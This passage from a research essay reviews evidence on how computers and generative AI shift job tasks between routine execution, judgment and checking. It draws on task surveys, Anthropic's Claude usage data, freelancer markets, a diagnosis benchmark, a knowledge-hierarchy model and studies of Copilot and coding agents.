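Case studies describe a few workplaces in detail, but those workplaces may not be typical. Spitz-Oener (2006), *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, used data on the tasks employees performed to study how skill requirements changed within West German occupations. An earlier paper from the same research, Spitz (2003), *IT Capital, Job Content and Educational Attainment*, used data on each person's tasks, technology and education at four points between 1979 and 1999. It reports that occupations moved toward analytical and interactive activities.

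In the later paper, Spitz-Oener finds that occupations required more complex skills than they had in 1979, and that the change was greatest in those that computerized fastest. The paper compares the same occupations over time, so the change can't come from people moving between occupations, such as from factory jobs to office jobs.

Deming (2021), in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, used the text of job ads to estimate the share of American jobs that require workers to make decisions. That share rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, with nearly half of the increase coming after 2007, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Increasing Earnings of Workers Who Can Make Good Decisions* (2021). Leaving out managers makes little difference to the trend.

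Americans' earnings growth over a career more than doubled between 1960 and 2017, and the age at which they earn most rose from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. Deming attributes a substantial part of this shift to growth in occupations that involve many decisions. That makes sense if people get better at making decisions with years of practice but can reach full speed at routine tasks quite early.

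Job ads are imperfect evidence, because an employer can ask for "decision-making" and then give the new hire very little to decide. Newspaper advertisers also had a reason to be brief that online advertisers don't have, so some of the increase may come from longer descriptions. In British surveys of workers, the share reporting significant discretion over their work fell after 2012. The British and American figures could both be accurate, since they cover different countries and measure different things.

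If the trend is real, it could still come from automation, workers' rising education or a changing mix of occupations. The mix of occupations is the easiest of these to test, and it explains only part of the trend, since most of the American increase in decision-making took place within occupations. Similarly, *The evolving U.S. occupational structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much as people moving between them to the decline of routine tasks in US help-wanted ads from 1960 to 2000.

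Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When more graduates are looking for work, employers may add responsibility to ordinary jobs because they can find people to handle it. Spitz-Oener estimates that changes in the content of occupations account for about 36% of the recent rise in the education of West German workers, so most of the rise had other causes. But some evidence counts against this explanation. The bank redesigned its upstairs jobs first and started to favor graduates afterward. In the United States, planning and analysis grew between 1970 and 1998 among workers at every level of education. And British employers asked for more degrees while their workers' discretion fell, so more education doesn't seem to lead automatically to more decision-making.

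The best evidence that automation raises skill requirements is that they rose most where computers spread fastest. But this may overstate the effect of computers, because firms often reorganize when they install new systems. Autor and colleagues give the example of a bank's upstairs department. In national statistics, the changes there would look like the effect of a computer system that eliminated jobs for high school graduates and made the remaining work more skilled, even though reorganization cut twice as many positions as the imaging system did.

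### How much the machine decided

The cases support the view that job design and the mix of remaining tasks mattered more than the machine, but some are stronger evidence than others. The nineteenth-century records provide numbers, although the one for the division of labor is only a correlation. The bank's two floors show that the mix of tasks mattered, but they aren't a clean natural experiment because the departments did different work to begin with. The better evidence that managers had a choice is that other banks bought the same technology and left the narrow upstairs jobs unchanged.

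The valve plants fit less well. Their demand for more skill was mainly associated with buying the new machine, and flexible manufacturing systems and design software did not show the same association. Plants probably still had some choice about who did the programming, as the early tape-controlled machines suggest, but the survey had no questions about plants that gave that work to someone else.

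In each of these workplaces, the machine influenced how employers designed the jobs. Imaging made it easy to pass a check from one person to another, which removed the main reason for not splitting the downstairs job. Faster setups made small custom batches profitable. Even in the nineteenth century, a powered machine was usually easier to learn than the equivalent hand skill, which made it cheaper to hire someone for that operation alone.

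Employers also had some judgment work left to assign because these machines couldn't do all of it. In 1999, five years after Cabot Bank introduced imaging, its software could read the amount on only 57% of checks. People had to read the rest and, when a deposit still didn't add up, work out why.

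## Whether AI takes the execution or the judgment

At Cabot Bank, people kept the judgment work partly because the software could barely read a check. Optimists expect a similar division of work with generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes one version of this view, in which AI takes over routine tasks and people concentrate on strategic thinking, creativity and dealing with one another. This only happens if AI takes the routine tasks, and researchers now have records of which tasks people use it for.

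### The tasks people bring to Claude

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched a random sample of a million conversations with its AI model Claude, from one week in November 2025, to the tasks in O\*NET. It wanted to know whether the matched tasks were the more skilled or the less skilled parts of people's jobs.

Official figures give the typical schooling for each occupation but not for each task, so Anthropic estimated the task figures. Its researchers turned the task descriptions into lists of numbers, as Autor and Thompson had done, and trained a statistical model on them to predict the schooling typical of each task's occupation. A task in a job that needs little schooling can therefore score high if it resembles the work of people with degrees. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model predicts 17.7 years for their task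 of searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case.

Anthropic estimates that the average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling, while the tasks people do with Claude need an average of 14.4, about the level of a two-year college degree. After Anthropic removed every task that appears in the Claude data, the remaining tasks needed less schooling than the original job in most occupations, but more in some.

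| Occupation | Tasks that people do with Claude | Tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Deciding whether developments in a field call for revisions (18.7 years); reviewing published material and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5); computing costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
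| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architects; meeting with boards |

The internet had already taken over simple bookings and left travel agents with planning elaborate trips. Claude can now help with that planning, which makes it the part of the job most exposed to AI. Anthropic suggests that Autor and Thompson's theory would predict lower pay and more jobs for travel agents and technical writers, and higher pay and fewer jobs for real estate managers.

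The calculation assumes that AI takes these tasks away completely, but the data show much less than that. In Anthropic's analysis of how much of each job Claude covers, a task counts as covered if it appears in at least 15 of every million conversations. Only 46% of the conversations were for work. Someone planning a family vacation may count as evidence that Claude does a travel agent's task. An agent could lose a customer that way, but the work agents do for the customers they keep doesn't change. In 52% of the conversations, people worked through the task with Claude or learned from Claude instead of handing the task over. They handed over tasks that need a lot of schooling about as often as tasks that need little.

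Claude also does worse on harder work. By its own assessment, it succeeded at 70% of the tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% of college-level ones. The length of the task made more difference. When companies' software called Claude directly, it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If the technical writer keeps the analyses that Claude gets wrong, the remaining job may be harder than the old one. Anthropic similarly suggests that AI could make skilled people's ability to assess its work more valuable.

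This protection is probably temporary. Anthropic drew the sample just before it released Claude Opus 4.5. On a software test by the evaluator METR, the earlier Sonnet 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person two hours, while Opus 4.5 completed half of those that take about five hours.

Years of schooling are also an imperfect guide to judgment. The calculation counts several kinds of teachers as losing skill because Claude can help with grading, advising students and research, which leaves them with lecturing and managing a classroom. But managing a classroom involves making decisions all day that no rule settles. Anthropic notes that wiring a circuit breaker scores low on schooling, though Autor and Thompson would call it expert work.

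Counting the tasks AI handles in a job doesn't show how much of the working day they fill. Anthropic therefore also weighted each task by the time it takes and by how often Claude succeeds at it. Radiologists rank higher on this measure than on a simple count of tasks. Claude can't do the hands-on and administrative parts of their job, but interpreting images and writing reports take most of their time, and Claude's success rate on both is high. A hospital that gave those two tasks to Claude would leave its radiologists with less of the work that takes years to learn.

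### Who uses AI, and for what

Another way to find out which tasks AI is taking is to ask workers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

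Bick and colleagues compared the answers with predictions based on exposure scores. The largest differences between the two are evidence against the idea that AI starts with the lowest-level work.

| Job or task | Predicted share of workers using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
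| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Resolving personnel or operational problems | 17% | 40% |
| Evaluating whether a project is feasible | 28% | 50% |

Managers and professionals use AI heavily for work that sounds like judgment, but few people use it for checking. Clerks use it less than expected. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks face more rules about confidential data and may have weaker technical skills or less reason to use AI. Most jobs with unexpectedly high use give people a lot of freedom in how they work.

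But people can use AI for a task without losing the task. A chief executive who asks ChatGPT for three ways to settle a dispute still has to choose one. The survey also misses receptionists who lost their jobs when their employers installed automated phone systems. Anthropic's data on how companies use Claude in their software cover some of this hidden automation. In about three-quarters of that use, companies hand the whole task to Claude, and the share that is office and administrative work is roughly twice as large as in ordinary conversations. The calculation about schooling used only the conversations, so it probably understates how much routine work AI is taking.

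The survey is further reason to doubt any calculation that removes whole tasks. No detailed task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it, and only 2.8% of tasks had more than half. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. So two technical writers in the same office may have very different jobs, one writing drafts and the other editing Claude's.

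Bick and colleagues also explain why records of conversations can mislead. An economics professor may ask an AI system to analyze data for a research project. In O\*NET, the professor's task is research, but software that has only the conversation to go on may classify it as data analysis, which belongs to other occupations. OpenAI's classification put more than 15% of its chats under editing written material, a task that O\*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. The task shares in Anthropic's March 2025 data agreed only weakly with the survey's (a correlation of 0.34). If the January 2026 data have the same problem, some of the tasks that Claude seems to take from technical writers may be parts of other people's jobs.

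In a later edition of the Index, covering spring 2026, Anthropic measured how much users let Claude decide, which is closer to judgment. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer. Building a website or a presentation scored high because it involves choosing among many possible designs.

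How much people delegated also depended on the product they used. Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out long tasks by itself, scored 0.37 points higher on average than the chat products. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. The user and Claude went back and forth 13 times in a typical chat that produced a blog post, while the typical user in Claude Code wrote one prompt. The difference persisted when the underlying model was the same, so the design of the tool changed how much people decided for themselves, much as the bank's managers did when they reorganized the upstairs department.

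Conversations about better-paid work involved more effort from both sides. Claude wrote about a third more per turn than it did for the lowest-paid work, and users took about 50% more turns. This supports the optimistic view more than the calculation about schooling does. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and many of them, especially the more experienced, said AI lacks judgment and management skills. More than a third still expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were regular Claude users, and 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

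### What clients pay for

If AI took only the routine part of a job, clients should still want the most skilled people for the rest. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tests this on Upwork, an online market where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. The study follows 49,610 freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

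For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang trained a model that used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win: the freelancer's own description, credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation on the platform and hourly rate. To find how much each kind contributed, they ran the model with every combination of the four and averaged the difference each one made. Then they compared work that AI can do much of, such as translation, with work it can do little of, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

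In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed work. Credentials account for 2.4 points of that fall. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

Some of the fall is arithmetic, because the four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts and freelancers in the most exposed work won about 7% fewer. Price is better evidence because its contribution rose even though the total fell. The advantage of a strong profile also shrank more in exposed work. According to UCLA Anderson Review, cheaper freelancers there won 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period. If clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand for expensive freelancers should have risen, but it didn't.

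Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make everyone's output similar, and so see little reason to pay for a better translator. But their study can't fully separate this from a change in the jobs clients post. A client who used to order a translation may now order a quick correction of a machine's draft, which needs less of a translator's skill. The result for freelancers is the same, but in the second case the job itself has lost its expert part. The profiles date from March 2026, so the study also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then, perhaps for lack of work.

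Neither explanation shows that judgment has disappeared. When clients can't rely on a freelancer's record, they have to decide for themselves whether a translation is good enough. Judgment may have moved from the translator to the client, who may not speak the second language.

Skill signals seem to hold up better where someone tests the work. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) examines Kaggle, a data science competition site that ranks entries by performance and allows contestants to use AI. Its medals still help predict later performance, though nearly all of that predictive power is gone after a year, as it was before generative AI. Many freelance jobs have no comparable test. Upwork's ratings from past clients come closest, and their contribution fell about as much as that of freelancers' self-descriptions.

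### Diagnosing difficult cases

The evidence so far covers which tasks people share with AI, but not whether people still have better judgment than AI working alone. Medical diagnosis is a good test of this because doctors often face cases that no rule settles.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes such a test. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the 304 cases correctly and the physicians 20%, according to *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025).

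Carvalho and colleagues object that only 21 physicians took part, and that they had to work without the textbooks and colleagues they would normally consult. With that help the physicians would probably have done better, so the gap likely overstates the system's lead over ordinary practice. They were also generalists, who in practice could refer a puzzling case to a specialist.

In a simulation, the physician can't notice that a patient is limping or seems frightened, and the information is already in a form software can read. Someone also has to decide on the correct answer beforehand, but real patients often arrive with several problems at once, and some get better before anyone finds out what was wrong.

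Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI takes only execution. MAI-DxO chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, then interpreted the findings, and patients go to a doctor for these decisions. King and Nori report that the system also reached the right diagnosis at lower cost than the physicians, so it didn't succeed simply by ordering every test.

The economists' narrower kind of judgment is working out what the patient wants, which diagnosis doesn't cover. Two patients with the same tumor may reasonably choose different treatments if one cares most about living longer and the other about staying out of the hospital. A machine's score on diagnosis doesn't measure how well it would discuss that choice with patients, or whether they would accept a machine in that role.

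Few medical workers have begun to hand over diagnosis to AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 4% of the workers who evaluate patients' or clients' conditions used generative AI for it, and 5% of those who prescribe treatments did. Bick and colleagues think rules, privacy and liability may be limiting use. These could protect doctors' role in the decision for a long time, even though doctors were not more accurate than AI on the simulated cases.

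### Below people or above them

In Garicano's model, workers pass the problems they can't solve up to solvers, and a firm can use AI in either role. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) analyzes how each choice affects people.

Each person has a level of knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve alone. Working on a problem takes one unit of time. A request for help takes a fraction $h$ of a unit from the solver, who may or may not know the answer. Workers need help with a share $1-z$ of their problems, so one solver can support

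$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

of them. If $h$ is one half and the workers can solve 60% of problems, a solver can support five. With a solver who knows the answer to 90% of problems, the team solves 4.5 problems in the time it would take the same six people to solve 3.9 separately.

AI then adds a large number of machine workers or solvers, all with the same knowledge. The next table gives the results when knowledge is spread evenly across the population and $h$ is one half, as in Ide and Talamàs's charts. Pay is measured in problems solved per unit of time.

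| | People doing routine work with help | People working alone | People solving exceptions | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 0% | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that can solve 42.5% of problems | 42% | 11% | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI that can solve 85% of problems | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The weaker AI creates more judgment work, as optimists expect. It does a lot of routine work cheaply, and firms need more people to handle the exceptions that this work produces. Someone at the 60th percentile of knowledge used to do routine work and now solves other people's problems. But people who know less than the AI stay in routine work. The best solvers now work with machines, so these workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, and pay at the bottom falls by a quarter.

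The stronger AI reverses this. It makes expert help cheap, so firms want more workers to use that help, and someone at the 80th percentile moves from solving exceptions back to routine work. The least knowledgeable workers gain because they can now ask a machine that solves 85% of problems. With either AI, workers whose knowledge equals the AI's lose the most from competing with it directly. Their pay falls by about 26% with the weaker AI and 15% with the stronger one.

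Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, either because it can't work alone or because the law forbids it. This helps the least knowledgeable workers most. If the AI can solve 85% of problems, their pay rises to 0.85, twice what they would earn if the same AI could also work alone, though the economy produces less. These workers take every problem they can't solve to the AI, so in this model a rule that limits AI to advising leaves people with the routine work and gives AI the hard cases, even if the rule is meant to keep judgment with people.

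Whether an AI system counts as strong or weak depends on the people around it. In a country where people know more, it takes more knowledge to become a solver, so the same software could push people up into problem-solving there and down into routine work in a country where people know less. After ChatGPT's release, US employers advertised fewer office jobs that need little knowledge and more executive ones, which suggests the weaker kind of AI. Those ads reflect what the systems of the time could do, and by 2025 Microsoft's system was already better at diagnosing written-up cases than generalist doctors working without textbooks or colleagues.

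The model gives everyone a job because it assumes there is always more work than people and machines can do. Ide and Talamàs show that if work is limited, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the people who know more specialize in the problems it can't solve. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off. Autor and Thompson describe a similar future, in which better and cheaper machines leave human expertise with no economic value.

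The model's most questionable assumption may be that people and machines can be ranked on one scale of knowledge, so that whichever knows more can solve everything the other can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. If people and AI know different things, the machine can try each case first and pass on the ones it fails to solve, and people may solve those more often than they would a random case. A nurse who knows that a patient often skips medication might solve a case that software with far more medical knowledge can't.

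Ide and Talamàs's model also leaves out disagreement about what the answer should be. Every problem in it has a solution that somebody either knows or doesn't, so the model can show who would diagnose a tumor but not who should decide whether to operate.

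## What workers do with the time AI saves

Most models that predict better jobs assume that workers spend the hours a machine saves on the rest of the job. Generative AI has so far saved far fewer hours than the 20 in the forty-hour example. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review of evidence from seven countries for the ILO, the United Nations' labor agency, found that workers report saving a few percent of their working hours, or perhaps one or two hours a week. A change that small is easy to miss, so it matters how each study measured what people did.

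### Where the saved hours go

The cleanest experiment comes from Microsoft. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, to a random half of participating workers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked all 7,137 participants through the records Microsoft's programs keep.

Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Copilot can summarize long email chains and draft replies, and people who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. A November 2025 version of the paper puts the reduction at two hours for workers who used the tool. Regular users also dealt with email in fewer, longer sittings, which gave them about four more hours of uninterrupted time a week.

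The records don't show where the saved hours went. People spent as long in meetings as before and wrote barely more documents. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers didn't change the nature of their work or take on new responsibilities. But the records don't cover the content of anyone's work, so someone who spent two free hours thinking about a difficult client would look the same as someone who went for a walk. The trial therefore provides only weak evidence about judgment work, though its evidence about email is strong.

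The change may be small partly because people can shorten their own emails but can't cancel a meeting by themselves. Participants in Microsoft's trial at 56 firms used Copilot most in meetings, usually to summarize them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which reports on the trial, suggests that better meetings may attract more work, such as extra brainstorming sessions. Workers opened Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest, and a person's employer predicted their use better than how they had worked before.

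Asking workers directly gives a clearer but less reliable answer. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and law. Among chatbot users, 85% said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Denmark's official records also show little sign that people simply worked less. Chatbot users' recorded hours and earnings changed by less than 2% relative to those of similar non-users.

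Workers say they put most of the time AI saves them back into work, but "other tasks" could mean judgment work, such as planning next year's budget, or routine work, such as catching up on expense claims.

### More coding and less managing

Programmers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, are a good test of whether AI shifts people from making things to managing. They write code, but they also sort bug reports, assign work and review changes that other people propose. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when GitHub, the largest site for such projects, gave some maintainers a free AI tool.

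Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers for two years. From June 2022, GitHub offered its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, free to maintainers of projects that ranked above a cutoff under a secret formula. Maintainers just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike, and none of them could manipulate a formula they didn't know, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the free access.

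Near the cutoff, coding made up about 44% of what developers without free access did on the site, and project management about 40%. Free access raised the coding share by 5.4 percentage points (12.4%) and lowered the project management share by 10 points (24.9%). Developers with free access reviewed fewer of other people's changes, assigned less work to others, and closed more of the reported problems themselves. They also worked in groups with about 17 fewer collaborators than the usual 22.

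These developers did less directing and checking, although they already did that work and should have been among the first to do more of it if AI moved people up to it. Frank Nagle, who worked on the study, explains this by saying that people do more of their core work when it takes less effort, as LaMontagne reports in *Beyond Productivity*. The paper's model describes a developer who divides limited effort between coding and management. When coding takes less effort, the developer always does more of it. Management shrinks if the two are good substitutes for the developer and grows if each makes the other more valuable, and the results suggest that they are substitutes. In the O-ring argument, by contrast, workers concentrate on the tasks that haven't been automated. Developers using Copilot still wrote code, so they could put the saved effort back into it.

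The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. By the paper's own figures, about 10% of developers just outside the cutoff ever used Copilot, and about 16% of those just inside it did. Even if all the additional users inside the cutoff had given up project management completely, the average share would have dropped by about 6 points, but Hoffmann and colleagues report a drop of 10 points. Unless Copilot also reduced the load on colleagues who never used it, something else must explain part of the change. The effect also shrank after the first year, to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management.

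The shares count actions on GitHub, so a two-hour review and a one-minute correction count equally, although Eastwood describes them as shares of time in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*. GitHub's public records also leave out private projects, and almost half of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer had no public activity on the site.

The study's most important limit is the tool developers used, a version of Copilot based on GPT-3, the generation of language models before ChatGPT. It suggested the next few lines as a person typed. Developers still wrote the program and judged the suggestions line by line. That judgment is a form of checking, but it appears in the records as coding. The study is therefore decent evidence about help with making something, but it doesn't test AI agents, which can write the whole program.

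### From data entry to clients

Accountants come closer to the optimists' prediction. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 of them and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used AI-based accounting software. The software sorts transactions into categories, summarizes contracts and flags anomalies. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used AI shifted about 8.5% of their time, or about 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as business communication and quality assurance.

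The time figure comes from a survey comparing how AI users and other accountants described their weeks, not from timing the same people before and after. The transaction records show other changes, such as firms closing their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and keeping ledgers that were 12% more detailed. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of dividing "payroll" into bonuses and benefits.

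It isn't clear how much of the saved time went to judgment. Quality assurance is checking work, and talking to a client could mean advising on whether to open a second shop or asking for a missing receipt. The accountants who used AI also served more clients each week, which would increase the time they spent communicating even if nothing else about the job had changed.

The firms had chosen to use AI, so they may already have differed from other firms. Choi and Xie (*Human + AI in Accounting*, 2025) acknowledge this problem in the registration for a follow-up experiment. In that experiment, about 300 accountants would do the same bookkeeping tasks, some with AI and some without.

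How much judgment people used in the time they saved also depended on their experience. Experienced accountants and junior staff both checked the software's suggestions, each of which comes with a confidence level. When confidence was low, experienced accountants tended to step in, while junior staff more often accepted the suggestion.

### New tasks and more monitoring

In Denmark, some of the saved time went into tasks that hadn't existed before. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the technology, 8% said it had given them entirely new tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them or offered training, the share was about 17%. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of the new tasks that involved AI:

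- About 42% were producing content, such as prompting a chatbot repeatedly to get usable marketing copy.
- About 35% were reviewing quality or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI.
- About 26% were fitting AI into the workplace, which included lawyers writing their organization's rules for using it.

Only the last group includes much work that resembles setting goals, and some of that work should disappear once the tools are in place. Most users had no new tasks, but checking made up a large part of the new work that did arise. The people who saved time weren't always the ones who did the checking. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it.

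*AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler, 2024) found a similar move toward monitoring in Germany before generative AI existed. It used surveys from 2006, 2012 and 2018 in which employees said which of 17 tasks they did. It measured AI by counting patents and estimating which industries would use each invention, then compared people in the same occupation across industries where AI had advanced at different speeds.

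Where AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share of abstract tasks in the average worker's job was about one percentage point lower, and the share of routine tasks was about one point higher. Robots reduced the share of routine tasks. People in AI-exposed industries were about three percentage points less likely to gather and document information, and more likely to monitor machines and technical processes. Gathmann and colleagues give the example of a broken machine, which software can now diagnose, whereas someone used to search the handbook or call the service company.

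The survey classes monitoring as routine, but the growth in monitoring came almost entirely from people who also worked with computers, and mostly from people who said their work was not often prescribed in every detail. So this kind of monitoring may involve some discretion, though probably less than finding the fault does.

Workers with degrees took on more monitoring than those without, but they also became about six percentage points more likely to teach or train people, which made up for the abstract work they lost. Workers without degrees had nothing comparable to move to, and their earnings over five years were about 2.5% lower where exposure was one standard deviation higher. Workers with degrees who stayed with their employer earned about 1.5% more.

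These effects are small, and they only slowed the growth of abstract tasks, which still became more common in German jobs overall between 2006 and 2018. The surveys also record only whether people do a task, so someone who monitors a machine for ten minutes a week counts the same as someone who does it all day. Patents show what technology an industry could have used, which may differ from what a particular employer bought.

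American evidence suggests that workers can shift their effort more easily when AI affects only a few of their tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared software that files expense reports, which leaves people free for everything else, with a customer service chatbot that does a little of every task. In data from 2010 to 2023, employment in an occupation fell within firms when AI affected more of its tasks on average, but the loss was smaller when the effect was concentrated in a few of them. They infer that workers put more effort into their remaining tasks, though they didn't observe this.

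### Programmers who use agents

Agents are a better test of whether people become supervisors, because an agent can write code, run it and correct it without a person typing any of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that agent use rose from 31% of developers in a large 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

The best evidence on how AI changes a programmer's week comes from *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which surveyed the same professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, when most of them used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code because of AI, and only 2% said they spent more. The table gives the average answers of the 88 people who rated every task in both rounds, where 1 means much less time than without AI, 3 means about the same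 and 5 means much more.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Reorganizing existing code | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

None of these changes is statistically reliable by itself. But the gap between the first three tasks, which involve creating code, and the last three, which involve checking it, widened significantly. Vella and Blincoe call this a shift from creation to verification. The average for the checking tasks was still slightly below 3 in April 2025, so the engineers weren't reporting many more hours of checking. Checking became a larger part of the job mainly because they wrote less code.

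Engineers didn't spend more time designing, the task on this list that comes closest to deciding what to build. If AI had freed them to think about the larger questions, design time should have increased.

Vella and Blincoe suspect that some of the missing hours went into what they call supervisory engineering work: directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting it. Their questionnaire had no category for this, so they infer it from engineers' written comments and the pattern in the ratings. Engineers also said they had become more productive but found it harder to stay absorbed in their work.

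People are poor judges of how AI affects the time their work takes, which weakens every survey in this section. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, developers believed that the AI coding tool Cursor had cut the time they needed by 20%, but the tool had increased it by 19%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and may well have disappeared since. The misjudgment is more worrying, because improved tools don't make people better at estimating how long their work takes.

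A later study, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), describes what supervising coding agents involves. Engineers explained where they had lost time using agents. Of 67 useful answers, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, including code that looked right but wasn't, 21% mentioned writing instructions and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned checking its work. One engineer described a point where prompting and reviewing took longer than the agent saved. Even so, 51% of the technical staff who used agents said the work had become less mentally demanding, while 31% said it had become more so. Their estimates of time saved left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so one person's time savings may have meant more reviewing for someone else.

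### Whether experience matters

In the GitHub study, developers with fewer years on the site and fewer followers shifted more toward coding than the others did. Agents may require a different skill, because someone has to notice when an agent has made a mistake.

Experienced programmers seem to keep close control over the work they give AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. Its title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI and don't review its code carefully. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small tasks when they worked on a company's live software, and one of them described runs of a few dozen seconds to a minute. They allowed about 20 minutes for a prototype, where mistakes do less harm. So the risk of the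 task, as well as the person's skill, affects how much work people hand over.

People also differ a lot in ways that the task doesn't explain. Among the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the freedom given to agents varied much more from one developer to another than it did across any one developer's activities. Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers and found that some handed over a whole task, while others had the agent solve it one part at a time and kept more of the planning for themselves.

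Experienced workers don't always check AI's work carefully. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers who used an agent on unfamiliar code. The types of users who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing that work themselves. One developer's code passed most of the tests, but the developer couldn't explain the solution.

Ten people are too few to settle much, and a more basic problem is that most of these studies recruited experienced developers and had no beginners to compare them with. Vella and Blincoe included junior engineers, but their sample was too small to support claims about differences between groups. The accounting study is still the more direct evidence that experience changes how people check AI's work.

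### Which kinds of judgment grew

The results look more consistent once setting goals, handling cases that rules don't settle, and checking are separate columns.

| Study | Setting goals | Hard cases | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, code completion | More new projects | More unfamiliar programming languages | Less review of other people's code |
| Choi and Xie, accounting software | Not measured | Perhaps more, through clients | More |
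| Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbots | A little, through rules for using AI | Not measured separately | About a third of new AI tasks |
| Gathmann and colleagues, earlier AI | Not measured | Less investigation, but more teaching by graduates | More monitoring |
| Vella and Blincoe, coding assistants | No change in design | No change in debugging | A larger share of the work |

Checking is the only kind of judgment work that grows in most of the studies. The exception is the GitHub study, which measured how much people checked other people's work and couldn't separate out their checking of AI output. None of the studies shows whether the extra checking was any good, or whether people who check more and make less will keep the ability to check.

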